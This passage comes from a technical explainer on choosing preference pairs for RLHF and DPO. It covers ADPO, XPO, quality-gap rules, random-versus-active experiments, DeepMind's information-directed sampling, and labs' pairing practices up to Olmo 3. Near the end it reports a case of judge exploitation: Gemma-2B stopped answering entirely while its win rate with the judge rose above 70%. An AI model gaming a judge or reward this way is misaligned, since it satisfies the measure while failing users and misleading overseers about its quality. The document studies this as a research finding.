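ADPO applies the idea to DPO. It computes the predicted gap |r(y) − r(y′)| using the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. It asks a rater if the gap is below a threshold Γ and otherwise trains on the policy's own prediction as the label. The paper's formula has the inequality reversed, but its text describes this version, and the query counts are consistent with it, rising from 16,000 to 43,000 as Γ rises from 1.0 to 1.8. At the recommended threshold of 1.5, ADPO asks a rater whenever the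 policy gives its favored answer less than about an 82% chance of being preferred.

ADPO uses a different kind of uncertainty from the one in the theory. APPO requests a label when its data contains few similar comparisons, while ADPO requests one when the predicted contest is close. ADPO would therefore request a label for pair A in the earlier example, where all the heads predict that raters are evenly split. It could also skip a pair when its prediction is confident but wrong, and then train the policy to repeat the mistake. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply to ADPO.

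The policy's own labels also seem to account for much of ADPO's benefit. Discarding the pairs the policy was confident about, instead of labelling them automatically, lowered the average benchmark score from 59.0 to about 58.5, slightly below ordinary DPO's.

### Exploration bonuses

All of these rules choose among answers that already exist, so they can't find the best kind of answer if the policy almost never writes it. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) give an example with only two possible answers, where the starting model rarely gives the better one. They prove that online DPO, which repeatedly samples pairs from the current policy and retrains on them, may fail to find the better answer for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β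 = 0.01, so a weaker penalty can make the failure last far longer, though what counts as a small β depends on the scale of the rewards.

Their algorithm, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that encourages the policy to try something new. In each round, the current policy writes one answer and the reference policy π₀, usually the starting model, writes another, ỹ. A rater compares them, and the algorithm retrains the policy π on all the comparisons so far by minimising

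α Σ log π(ỹ) − Σ log σ(β log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − β log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)))

where y₊ is the preferred answer in each comparison and y₋ the rejected one. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first penalises the policy for giving high probability to answers that the reference policy has already supplied, so probability moves to other answers. In the language of bandit theory this is optimism: the policy acts as though better answers exist elsewhere, and either finds them or learns that they don't. XPO needs no ensemble and no ranking of candidates, and Xie and colleagues describe it as a one-line change to online DPO.

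Their theorem bounds the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best achievable policy. This number grows with log|Π|/ε², where |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and with a coverability coefficient, which measures how well a single distribution of answers could cover what all those policies might write. The theorem assumes that the best policy is among those the model can represent and that no policy's probabilities differ too much from the reference's. The error bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of the rewards, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of this factor. With R = 3, the factor is about 400, which multiplies the number of comparisons by more than 160,000.

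Xie and colleagues regard the exponential factor as an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, attribute it to the choice of pairs. If the reference policy mostly writes poor answers, the current policy wins nearly every comparison, and the labels provide little information about which of its own answers is best. Taking both answers from the current policy can also fail. In their example with one good answer and two bad ones, a related algorithm called VPO can keep comparing the two bad answers, even though the important uncertainty is how each compares with the good one.

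They prove that both failures can last for exponentially many rounds, but not that this usually happens. For the comparison with a fixed reference, the proof guarantees only a 1 in 64 probability of a 0.01 shortfall in the regularised reward.

Li and Yan address this by comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, so that the opponent improves over time. The algorithm's regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) over T rounds, which is close to √T when β is small, with no exponential factor. But they prove this only for a fixed list of answers with no prompts, and the bound grows with at least the square of the list's length. There are far too many possible paragraphs for such a bound to be useful.

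### Which assumptions large networks break

The theorems for linear scores require features that stay fixed during training. Training a large reward model also changes its features, so an information matrix computed earlier may describe features the model no longer uses. Engineers can freeze the backbone, but this limits what the reward model can learn, and Dwaracherla and colleagues list their frozen backbone as a limitation for this reason. If the backbone changes, an algorithm has to approximate the model as linear around its current weights. Liu and colleagues warn that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are.

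The proofs also assume realizability, meaning some setting of the model's weights reproduces the raters' true choice probabilities or, in XPO's case, the best policy. If raters want different things, no setting fits, and an algorithm that keeps requesting labels to resolve the disagreement will never finish.

APPO's assumption about Δ is especially hard to satisfy for language. Almost any good answer has a paraphrase that is very slightly worse, so the smallest gap is nearly zero and the bound d²/Δ² is very large.

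The algorithm that Zhao and Jun analyse also requires a second round of labelling. The confidence bound behind its guarantee holds only for comparisons chosen without looking at earlier labels, so once the algorithm has selected its comparisons, it has raters judge all of them again and fits the final reward model to the new labels alone. A developer would be unlikely to pay for this second round, which the greedy rule skips.

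Even if all the assumptions held, the bounds would be too loose to set a budget. The last layer of LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, produces 4,096 features. With that many features, the formula for the initial phase of Zhao and Jun's algorithm gives more than 20 billion labels. In XPO's bound, log|Π| alone is about 78 billion for a model of that size stored at 16 bits per parameter. These figures are upper limits from conservative proofs, and the algorithms may need far fewer labels. The theorems are more useful for explaining why a rule might fail, such as by comparing two bad answers forever, than for predicting how many labels it would save.

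### Pairs with a large quality gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) starts from the data that the policy will train on. It builds on the delta learning hypothesis (Geng and colleagues, 2025), which holds that the difference in quality between two answers matters more for training than how good either one is. Rules that minimise regret tend to compare two strong answers, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that such pairs give the policy little to learn from.

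Their system collects candidates from 30 open-weight models and scores them with an ensemble of heads on a frozen backbone. For each answer, it computes a lower bound L and an upper bound U, which are the average score minus and plus a fixed multiple of the heads' standard deviation. Since only differences between scores are meaningful, one head could rate every answer far higher than another does, and the spread would look like uncertainty. Infomax doesn't have this problem. To prevent it here, the team adds a penalty that keeps each head's scores centred near zero.

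It proposes two selection rules:

- **Double reversed Thompson sampling** draws a random score between L and U for every candidate and takes the answer with the highest. It then draws a new set of scores and takes the answer with the lowest, redrawing if it gets the same answer twice.
- **DeltaUCB** selects the pair with the largest value of σ(U(y) − L(y′)), which is the chance that y beats y′ if y is as good, and y′ as bad, as the bounds allow. It involves no random draws.

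Both rules favour a large expected gap, but they can also select uncertain answers, because a wide range can produce an extreme draw or bound. Melikidze and colleagues support the rules with experiments that use a judge model instead of human raters.

The rules choose very different pairs from the four answers scored earlier. The table uses one standard deviation across the heads as the margin of error.

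| Rule | Pair selected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infomax | B1 and B2 | Largest variance in the forecasts |
| Near-tie greedy rule | B1 and B2 | Estimated gap of zero and the largest margin of error |
| Double Thompson sampling | C1 and C2 | Each has the top score from two of the heads |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | C1 or C2 with B1 or B2 | One C answer always scores highest and one B answer lowest |
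| DeltaUCB | C1 or C2 with B1 or B2 | Optimistic chance of winning above 99% |

Near-tie rules and quality-gap rules therefore select opposite kinds of pairs. The near-tie rule ranks any pair with one B answer and one C answer last, because the winner is already clear, while the quality-gap rules choose only such pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a rule that filters first by the policy's uncertainty and then by the reward margin.

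Comparing two answers with nearly equal scores helps in fitting a reward model, but the resulting label is mostly noise for a policy that treats each label as correct. Raters choose the worse answer 47.5% of the time when the score gap is 0.1, compared with 5% when it is 3. This suggests using near-ties to train reward models and large gaps for DPO, although Melikidze and colleagues report that their rules also produced good data for reward models.

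ADPO would not request a paid label for a pair whose winner is this predictable. Its predicted gap between a C answer and a B answer would be about 3.4, well above the threshold, so it would label the pair itself and still train on it. ADPO and the quality-gap rules therefore both include clear contrasts in the training data, but only the quality-gap rules pay to have them checked. Geng and colleagues go further than ADPO by pairing answers from a small and a large model of the same family and assuming that the large one wins. There is some reason to check such labels, because when Melikidze and colleagues tried the small-and-large pairing, it worked well for DPO but produced worse reward models than random pairs did.

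## Whether those algorithms beat random choice

The simplest alternative to a selection rule is to draw two candidate answers at random and send them to a rater. This takes almost no computation and can't waste labels by acting on a wrong estimate. Three teams compared random choice with active selection in 2026 and got different results. In one experiment, which trained a policy with DPO, the quality-gap rules clearly beat random choice, but older bandit rules did worse than random choice. In another, active selection brought no consistent gain and took 20 times as long. In the third, from Google DeepMind, a system that chose pairs by uncertainty needed less than a tenth as many labels as conventional training, but it also differed from conventional training in other ways.

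### Answers from 30 models

Melikidze and colleagues took about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had 30 open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answer each one. A judge model, Qwen 3 235B, scored every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average won the comparison. The team computed all the answers and scores in advance, then simulated collecting the data in batches of 64 prompts. For each prompt, an active rule picked a pair of answers and the system revealed the winner. The ensemble trained on the new results before the next batch.

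Each rule produced a full dataset, which the team used to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model, both starting from the same eight-billion-parameter model. They tested the policy on GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following precise instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) and AlpacaEval 2 (where a judge model compares the policy's answers with those of a reference model). They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, which measures how well it picks out the best answer. The table shows gains over the starting model, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

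| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Mean gain, four policy benchmarks | Mean gain without AlpacaEval 2 | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +0.046 | +0.036 | +0.278 |
| Best of four random answers, with one of the others | 4 | +0.036 | +0.025 | +0.287 |
| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.019 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.013 | +0.230 |
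| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.083 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.067 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.052 | +0.318 |
| Small and large Qwen 3 models | 0 | +0.137 | +0.077 | +0.100 |

The two quality-gap rules, double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, improved the policy more than two and a half times as much as random choice did. Infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB all did worse than random choice. (MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case chance of beating any other, then pairs it with the answer most likely to beat it.) With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, the quality-gap rules also produced better policies than random choice did with 60,000.

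The judge's scores may explain these results. In random pairs, the winner averaged 4.52 and the loser 3.56. Double Thompson sampling found better answers but paired them with others almost as good, averaging 4.86 and 4.58. Infomax mostly chose small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict, and its pairs averaged 3.67 and 3.16. Double reversed Thompson sampling paired strong winners with very weak losers, averaging 4.75 and 1.97, which gave DPO a much clearer contrast to learn from.

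AlpacaEval 2 has a large effect on these averages. The starting model scored only 0.083 on it, which left more room to improve than on the other benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 makes up a quarter of the mean but accounts for 51% of the gain for double reversed Thompson sampling and 58% for DeltaUCB. Without it, the lead over random choice shrinks from 0.081 to 0.047 for double reversed Thompson sampling and from 0.074 to 0.031 for DeltaUCB. Most of the remaining lead comes from TruthfulQA. On IFEval, DeltaUCB did no better than random choice.

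The order changes on RewardBench 2. Infomax moves from joint last to slightly ahead of random choice, although the team does not treat differences below 0.02 on this benchmark as significant. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB remain well behind. In RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because a model that classifies preferences more accurately does not necessarily train a better policy. The disagreement between the two columns is an example of that problem, so any ranking of these rules depends on what the data is for.

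The quality-gap rules' lead in reward modelling is also less certain than the table suggests. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated both rules with five random seeds, the RewardBench 2 gains averaged +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as random choice achieved in its single run. The policy gains averaged +0.114 and +0.101, still far above random choice. The higher figures in the table may partly reflect tuning, because the team chose each active rule's settings using results on the same benchmarks, with separate settings for DPO and reward modelling. Random choice has no settings to tune. But the team tuned infomax and the other bandit rules with an equally large search, so tuning does not explain why they lost to the quality-gap rules.

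In the last row of the table, pairing a small model with a large one (0.6 and 32 billion parameters) gave the best DPO result, and this method needs no labels. Much of the benefit of DPO seems to come from the contrast between strong and weak answers, which a developer can often create without collecting labels. The same method did poorly in reward modelling, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the data's lack of diversity.

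The training loss mattered as much as the selection rule. The team repeated the experiment with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that use the same kind of pairs.

| Rule | Mean gain with DPO | Mean gain with IPO | Mean gain with SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Best of four random answers, with one of the others | +0.036 | +0.135 | +0.181 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
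| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

Switching from DPO to SimPO while keeping random pairs raised the gain by 0.120, more than either quality-gap rule added under DPO. With SimPO, double reversed Thompson sampling led random choice by only 0.015, which equals the standard deviation between SimPO runs. Random choice needed a large dataset to get that close, so the quality-gap rules still saved labels. A developer with plenty of data might gain more from changing the loss than from changing how it selects pairs. With Infomax and IPO, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to almost zero.

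The team also varied the pool of models while keeping double reversed Thompson sampling and DPO. The gain in this test was +0.112 with all 30 models but only +0.017 with the 15 largest, which was below what random choice had achieved with the full pool. The 15 smallest models gave +0.073, and a pool of the five largest and five smallest gave +0.090. A quality-gap rule therefore works poorly when all the models are strong, because they produce too few poor answers to choose from.

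### Answers from one policy

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Giyeong Oh, Junghyun Lee and colleagues tested a narrower pool, in which every answer came from the model in training. They used online DPO to train Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The training data covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples for each. The judges that labeled the data included a weak reward model built on DeBERTa, a stronger one called Skywork, a safety-focused one called Beaver, and three versions of GPT-5. The team ran each combination with three random seeds.

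They measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before DPO. The same judge had also labelled the pairs, so a model could raise this win rate by exploiting the judge's mistakes. They therefore also tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, mostly of common sense and factual knowledge.

Their active rule ranks prompts by entropy, which is high when the policy gives its own answers low probability. From the top prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward, the score that DPO derives from the policy's probabilities. This resembles a quality-gap rule, but the gap comes from the policy itself instead of a separately trained ensemble. Using the policy is a serious handicap at the start, because implied reward depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The two begin as the same model, so every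 gap is initially zero. Later gaps reflect only what the policy has learned from the few labels collected so far.

The experiment covers 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in ten. In six of those ten, the models trained on randomly chosen data had lost more than nine percentage points of benchmark accuracy on average, so active selection was being compared with a model that had partly collapsed. In the other four, its win rate was at most two points higher. The table shows some of the most informative cases.

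| Data and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random (points) | Accuracy change, active (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
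| Instructions, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.63 | −9.40 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

With the GPT-5 judges, random choice beat active selection in all six combinations. In the first row, the model trained with active selection scored slightly lower with the judge than the model before training. Results for general ability were more mixed. With GPT-5-mini on harmlessness, active selection led to better benchmark accuracy for all three models tested, but only by about one point or less.

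The strongest evidence for active selection comes from Gemma-2B. On harmlessness, random choice led to large average losses of accuracy with both Beaver and DeBERTa, while active selection kept accuracy almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile models. With Beaver, however, the standard deviation across the three runs with random choice was 15.9 points. A loss of about 30 points in one run and almost none in the other two would produce roughly that average and spread, so this advantage may come from a single failed run. Active selection did not protect the same model on instruction following with Skywork. It also led to a large average loss for Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa, where random choice had caused none.

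One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 180.93 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random choice. The extra time went on generating a pool of candidates and scoring them. The ratio depends heavily on the system. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that their active-learning loop used about 32 GPU hours, compared with 600 for generating the answers. An extra three minutes also matters less if the system then has to wait for human raters.

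*Random Is Hard to Beat* is good evidence against using this particular rule with small models, but Oh and colleagues tested no other active rule and no model above seven billion parameters. The direction of the rule is also open to question. Oh and colleagues follow Muldrew and colleagues (2024) and choose the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. The version of Muldrew's certainty rule in *CoAct* (2026) instead chooses the pairs whose winner the model is least sure about, so a negative result for one version is weak evidence about the other.

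### Online updating and choice of pairs

The Google DeepMind experiment had a different purpose. Asghari and colleagues wanted to know how far better algorithms could reduce the number of labels that RLHF needs, and they compared four ways of training a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model:

- **Offline:** The starting model writes all the answers. The reward model trains on all the comparisons, and only then does the policy train against the reward model.
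- **Periodic:** After every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, the system trains a new reward model and policy on all the data so far. The new policy writes the next set of answers.
- **Online:** The system updates the reward model and policy after every batch of 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 answers, and the system picks two at random for comparison.
- **Information-directed:** This works like the online scheme, but an ensemble of 100 heads picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most. This is the infomax rule applied to the policy's own 16 answers.

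The prompts came from an internal Google collection, with 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained by Google on real human feedback replaced the raters. It scored both answers and picked a winner at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability given by the scores. The same reward model then compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's.

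With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the information-directed scheme matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from both updating continuously and choosing better pairs. Comparing the information-directed scheme with the online scheme isolates the effect of choosing better pairs fairly well, because both update equally often and train the policy on a single reward estimate rather than on the ensemble. The information-directed scheme uses a slightly larger network for that estimate, but the team found that the larger network did not help the other schemes.

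The online scheme did better than offline training, and information-directed selection did better still. Asghari and colleagues show the win rates only in graphs and do not state how much of the tenfold saving came from online training and how much from selection. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, also concludes that periodic and online training help but do not close the gap. Choosing pairs therefore helped in this experiment, but that alone must account for less than the full tenfold saving.

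Periodic training could not have matched the tenfold saving, because it makes its first update only after 25,600 comparisons. Until then, it collects the same kind of data as offline training. The team says a shorter period should help, but it would mean training new models from scratch more often.

The gap between offline and online training comes from more than the schedule. For each labelled prompt, the online policy also trains on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest among the 16. It then does the same with 64 more prompts that have no labels. The offline policy trains on random pairs. The online scheme also adds what the team calls an affirmative nudge, a small positive number added to the training signal for each answer. Without it, performance rose for a while and then fell sharply. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the fall, but neither worked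 as well as the nudge. A developer who only updated more often might not get the same benefit.

An example in the paper helps explain why the choice of pairs can matter even when one policy writes every answer. The prompt asks whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so choosing between them would teach the reward model almost nothing. The highest-variance pair is "positive" and "Neutral", which differ in meaning. Random choice will sometimes select near-duplicates for labeling, especially when a prompt calls for a short answer.

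The most striking claim is that the saving would reach 1,000-fold with a million comparisons. Nobody ran that experiment. Asghari and colleagues fitted the following curve to the win rates of each of the two schemes and extended it:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n comparisons, and a is the number of comparisons at which w reaches 50%, where the trained and starting models are equally good. The constant b sets how quickly the loss rate falls, with each doubling of the data multiplying it by 2^(−b). The team does not print the fitted values, but we can derive the form of the projected saving by setting the two curves equal. If b is bₑ for the information-directed scheme and bₒ for offline training, the saving grows in proportion to n^(bₑ/bₒ − 1).

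The team measured the tenfold saving at 20,000 comparisons in its simulation, but the 1,000-fold saving at a million is a guess about what would happen far outside it. For the saving to grow that much, bₑ must be about 2.2 times bₒ. If the ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million would be about 70-fold, so the projection depends strongly on small differences in how the curves bend. It also requires extending the offline curve to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as the team used. The formula assumes that both schemes would eventually win every comparison, but either could level off earlier.

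### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from which models wrote the answers. With 30 models of very different sizes, a quality-gap rule can find a pair with an obvious winner for almost any prompt. Answers from one policy are more alike, so the rule has fewer large gaps to choose from. In the test with only the 15 largest models, the rule that did so well with the full pool gained almost nothing. Oh and colleagues had an even more uniform pool, and their rule also estimated the gaps less accurately.

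Infomax has the opposite problem. In a mixed pool, it finds the most uncertainty among small, erratic models, so it collects comparisons between mediocre answers. It cannot do this when the current policy writes all the candidates, and the uncertain answers improve as the policy does. This may be why infomax worked well in the 2026 DeepMind system but trailed double Thompson sampling in the 2024 experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues, where the policy never changed. Asghari and colleagues do not compare the two rules directly, so this explanation is untested.

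Which pairs are best also depends on the training method. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, so a near-tie that is worth labelling can still be a poor training example. A separate reward model removes this conflict. In the DeepMind system, raters see the pair with the most uncertain outcome, while the policy also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which need no label of their own. In effect, the system uses infomax to collect labels and something like a quality-gap rule to train the policy. The DeepMind team also tried updating the policy without a reward model, but the results were not competitive with their online scheme.

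This fits Melikidze and colleagues' finding that infomax was one of the worst rules for DPO but about as good as random choice for reward modelling. It also suggests that the negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat* applies mainly to direct training on the selected pairs, so uncertainty may still help a system like DeepMind's.

Finally, the three teams used different baselines. Offline training is a weak baseline because its reward model learns only from the starting policy's answers, and the answers it has to score become less familiar as the policy changes. Random pairs from the current policy are a stronger baseline because they change with the policy. Oh and colleagues compared their rule only with this stronger baseline, while DeepMind's tenfold figure is relative to the weaker one. Melikidze and colleagues used random pairs, but under DPO, where random pairs did far worse than under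 SimPO. A report that active selection saves 90% of labels is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline it refers to and how well that baseline was tuned.

### What a simulated rater leaves out

None of the three teams collected new judgements from people, which made it affordable to compare many rules on the same prompts. Melikidze and colleagues chose a judge model for that reason. Recent studies also commonly avoid collecting new judgements. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) simulates the process by retrieving a matching comparison from a stored dataset whenever the algorithm selects two language models to compare. Zhao and Jun report better sample efficiency than earlier methods on existing preference datasets and synthetic data. Stored labels can come from real people, but an algorithm that replays them can select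 only comparisons already in the dataset, so it cannot get labels for new answers from a policy that has just changed.

DeepMind's simulated rater makes simpler mistakes than human raters do, because each choice is an independent draw that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Human raters can have lasting differences in taste, get tired, or prefer longer answers without noticing. The simulator has only one set of preferences, so an uncertainty rule never wastes labels on lasting disagreements between raters. Its underlying model is much larger than the nine-billion-parameter model being trained, which makes its preferences harder to learn, but they are still consistent.

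The judge in the 30-model experiment did not simulate even random human mistakes. It ran at temperature zero, which removes random sampling, so its verdict on a near-tie was essentially fixed. People would often disagree about such pairs. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB select many near-ties, so they would probably do worse with human raters than they did here. Quality-gap rules select pairs that are easier to judge, so their advantage under DPO may carry over to human raters better than the other results.

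A simulated rater can also have consistent biases. Melikidze and colleagues checked their judge against human choices on AlpacaEval data and found 62.7% agreement, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human labels, but the rest comes from the judge and people preferring different things. An efficient selection rule would help a policy learn the judge's preferences faster, even where people don't share them.

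The danger is greatest when the same judge provides the labels and measures success, as in the other two experiments. Oh and colleagues tracked Gemma-2B as it trained on labels from Beaver. At the start, its answers to 16 test prompts averaged 206 characters. After 300 steps, 15 of the 16 answers were empty, and from step 500 all were. Over the same period, its win rate rose above 70%. Human raters would have noticed that the model had stopped answering. DeepMind used a much stronger judge, and the example answers in its paper are sensible, but a win rate from the same simulator does not measure how much of the improvement people would recognise.

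People also respond to things that are not in a reward model's input. Lambert notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, and that researchers have not thoroughly studied how small interface changes affect people's behaviour. Two long explanations take more effort to compare than two one-word answers, but each comparison counts as one label in all three experiments. If an uncertainty rule tends to select pairs that take longer to judge, it will save a smaller share of the raters' time than of the labels.

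Human raters are also much slower than a simulator. DeepMind's system updates more than 3,000 times to process 200,000 comparisons in batches of 64, and each update needs the labels from the previous batch. A simulated rater can supply them immediately. With human raters, the system would have to either wait for each full batch or choose the next pairs using an older model. The experiment did not test how much of the saving would remain with these delays.

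## How labs form pairs and schedule labelling

Companies that publish their training methods use much simpler methods to choose pairs than the algorithms in the last two sections. They usually take the two answers from different models, so that the answers are likely to differ, and have raters or a judge model compare them. The table covers Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset (2024), and Ai2's *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025). When they explain how they formed pairs, none of these teams mentions an ensemble or any other uncertainty estimate.

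| Project | What makes the two answers differ | Who compares them |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Two variants of the model, at varying temperatures | Human raters, with four grades of preference |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Two models with different training data or methods | Human raters, with four grades; some also edit the winner |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Different models, mostly several generations of Nvidia's own | Three or more human raters per pair |
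| *Tulu 3* | A pool of models of different sizes and families | GPT-4o, which scores four answers per prompt |
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning model | One large and one very small model | Nobody; the large model's answer always wins |

### Which models write the answers

For Llama 2, raters wrote a prompt and then chose between answers from two variants of the model. Meta also varied the temperature to make the answers more diverse. After training a new version, it sampled answers from both that version and the previous one, so it could use the labels it was already buying to check whether the new version was better. For Llama 3, Meta added specialist models, such as one trained mostly on code.

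The Llama 2 raters graded each preference from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta used the grades to add a margin m to the reward model's loss:

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)

A clear win gets a large margin m, which pushes the two scores further apart. With margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest helpfulness comparisons, but only from 62.5% to 62.9% overall. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the dataset grew.

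On pairs with the lowest grade, the final helpfulness model was right only 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Such pairs also became more common as Llama 2 improved, because raters increasingly saw two good answers. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs that raters had graded "better" or "significantly better". This quality-gap rule relied on the raters' own estimate of the gap, so Meta still had to pay for the labels it discarded. An algorithm that predicted near-ties before labelling could have avoided some of that expense.

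Anthropic had done something similar in 2022, leaving out comparisons with the weakest grade of preference and giving the rest equal weight (Bai and colleagues, 2022, quoted in the 2025 survey *Decoding Alignment*). But the OpenAI team behind the 2020 Reddit summariser had found that keeping low-confidence labels worked better, and Meta gives no experiment to support its filter. The case for discarding near-ties is stronger for DPO than for a reward model, but Meta discarded them for both.

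Llama 3's raters could also improve the answer they chose, by rewriting it or telling the model what to change. This gave Meta three ranked answers to one prompt: edited, chosen and rejected. Editing takes raters longer than choosing, but it can create a quality gap when the two original answers are about equally good.

The HelpSteer series is unusual because Nvidia released its human data. Most answers in HelpSteer2 came from Nvidia's own models, with some from the open model Mixtral and a few from human writers. Raters first scored each answer separately on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. For HelpSteer2-Preference, they compared the same pairs directly and explained their choices. HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) has more than 40,000 comparisons and extends to coding and languages other than English. Lambert describes the series as the largest recent release of human preference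 data for models.

For Tülu 3, Ai2 replaced the human raters with GPT-4o, which scored each of four answers from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities as the judge in the 30-model experiment. Ai2 paired the highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with one of the others as the rejected one. For some prompts, Ai2 included an answer from the model being trained, so the data was partly on-policy. The best of four answers tends to be strong, but how much better it is than the rejected answer depends on which models answered.

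### How delta learning reached Olmo 3

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues at the University of Washington and Ai2 tested how much of the Tülu 3 process was necessary. They kept its prompts and starting model but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one, and they used no judge to compare the answers. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation, and the team avoided a GPT-4o bill of roughly $10,000. The trained model averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 when trained on Tülu 3's own data and 57.2 before preference training.

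Surprisingly, the preferred answers came from a model no stronger than the one being trained. A small experiment with bold headings shows how this can work. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO instead to make it prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO had taught the model to write more headings, and it went far beyond the number in either example.

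Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simple linear classifier. Let α₀ measure how closely the student's weights point in the ideal direction, with 1 meaning perfect alignment, and let α₊ and α₋ do the same for the models that supply the preferred and rejected labels. Training improves the student, with high probability, if

(α₊ − α₋)(1 − α₀²) > α₀s

where s measures how far the difference between the two suppliers lines up with the student's existing errors. The left side depends on the gap between the suppliers, so both can be weaker than the student. In a model with many weights, s is usually close to zero. The proof also requires training to stop before the student picks up the suppliers' errors.

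When GPT-4o judged the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, it preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of them. This rate varies between pairs of models. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates that, on the HelpSteer3 data, Qwen 7B beats Qwen 0.5B 98% of the time and Llama 8B beats Llama 1B 80% of the time. Qwen 7B also beats the larger Llama 8B 72% of the time, so size is a poor guide when comparing models from different families.

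*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based labels against known answers. Exact matching found one correct and one wrong answer in only about a fifth of the pairs, mostly because both answers were wrong in the others. In that fifth, the size-based labels were right about two-thirds of the time on reasoning tasks and 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on agent tasks.

Two open developers soon used this kind of pairing at scale. Hugging Face released its small model SmolLM3 in July 2025, the same month the delta learning paper appeared, so its team may have arrived at the idea independently. For the model's reasoning mode, Hugging Face treated answers from Qwen 3 32B as preferred and answers from Qwen 3 0.6B as rejected. Ai2 used the same two models for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, with 200,000 prompts. Further training to imitate Qwen 3 32B had made Olmo worse, but pairing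 that model's answers with much weaker ones helped. After DPO, the seven-billion-parameter version rose from 69.6 to 74.6 on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench (programming), but lost two points on both MATH and IFEval.

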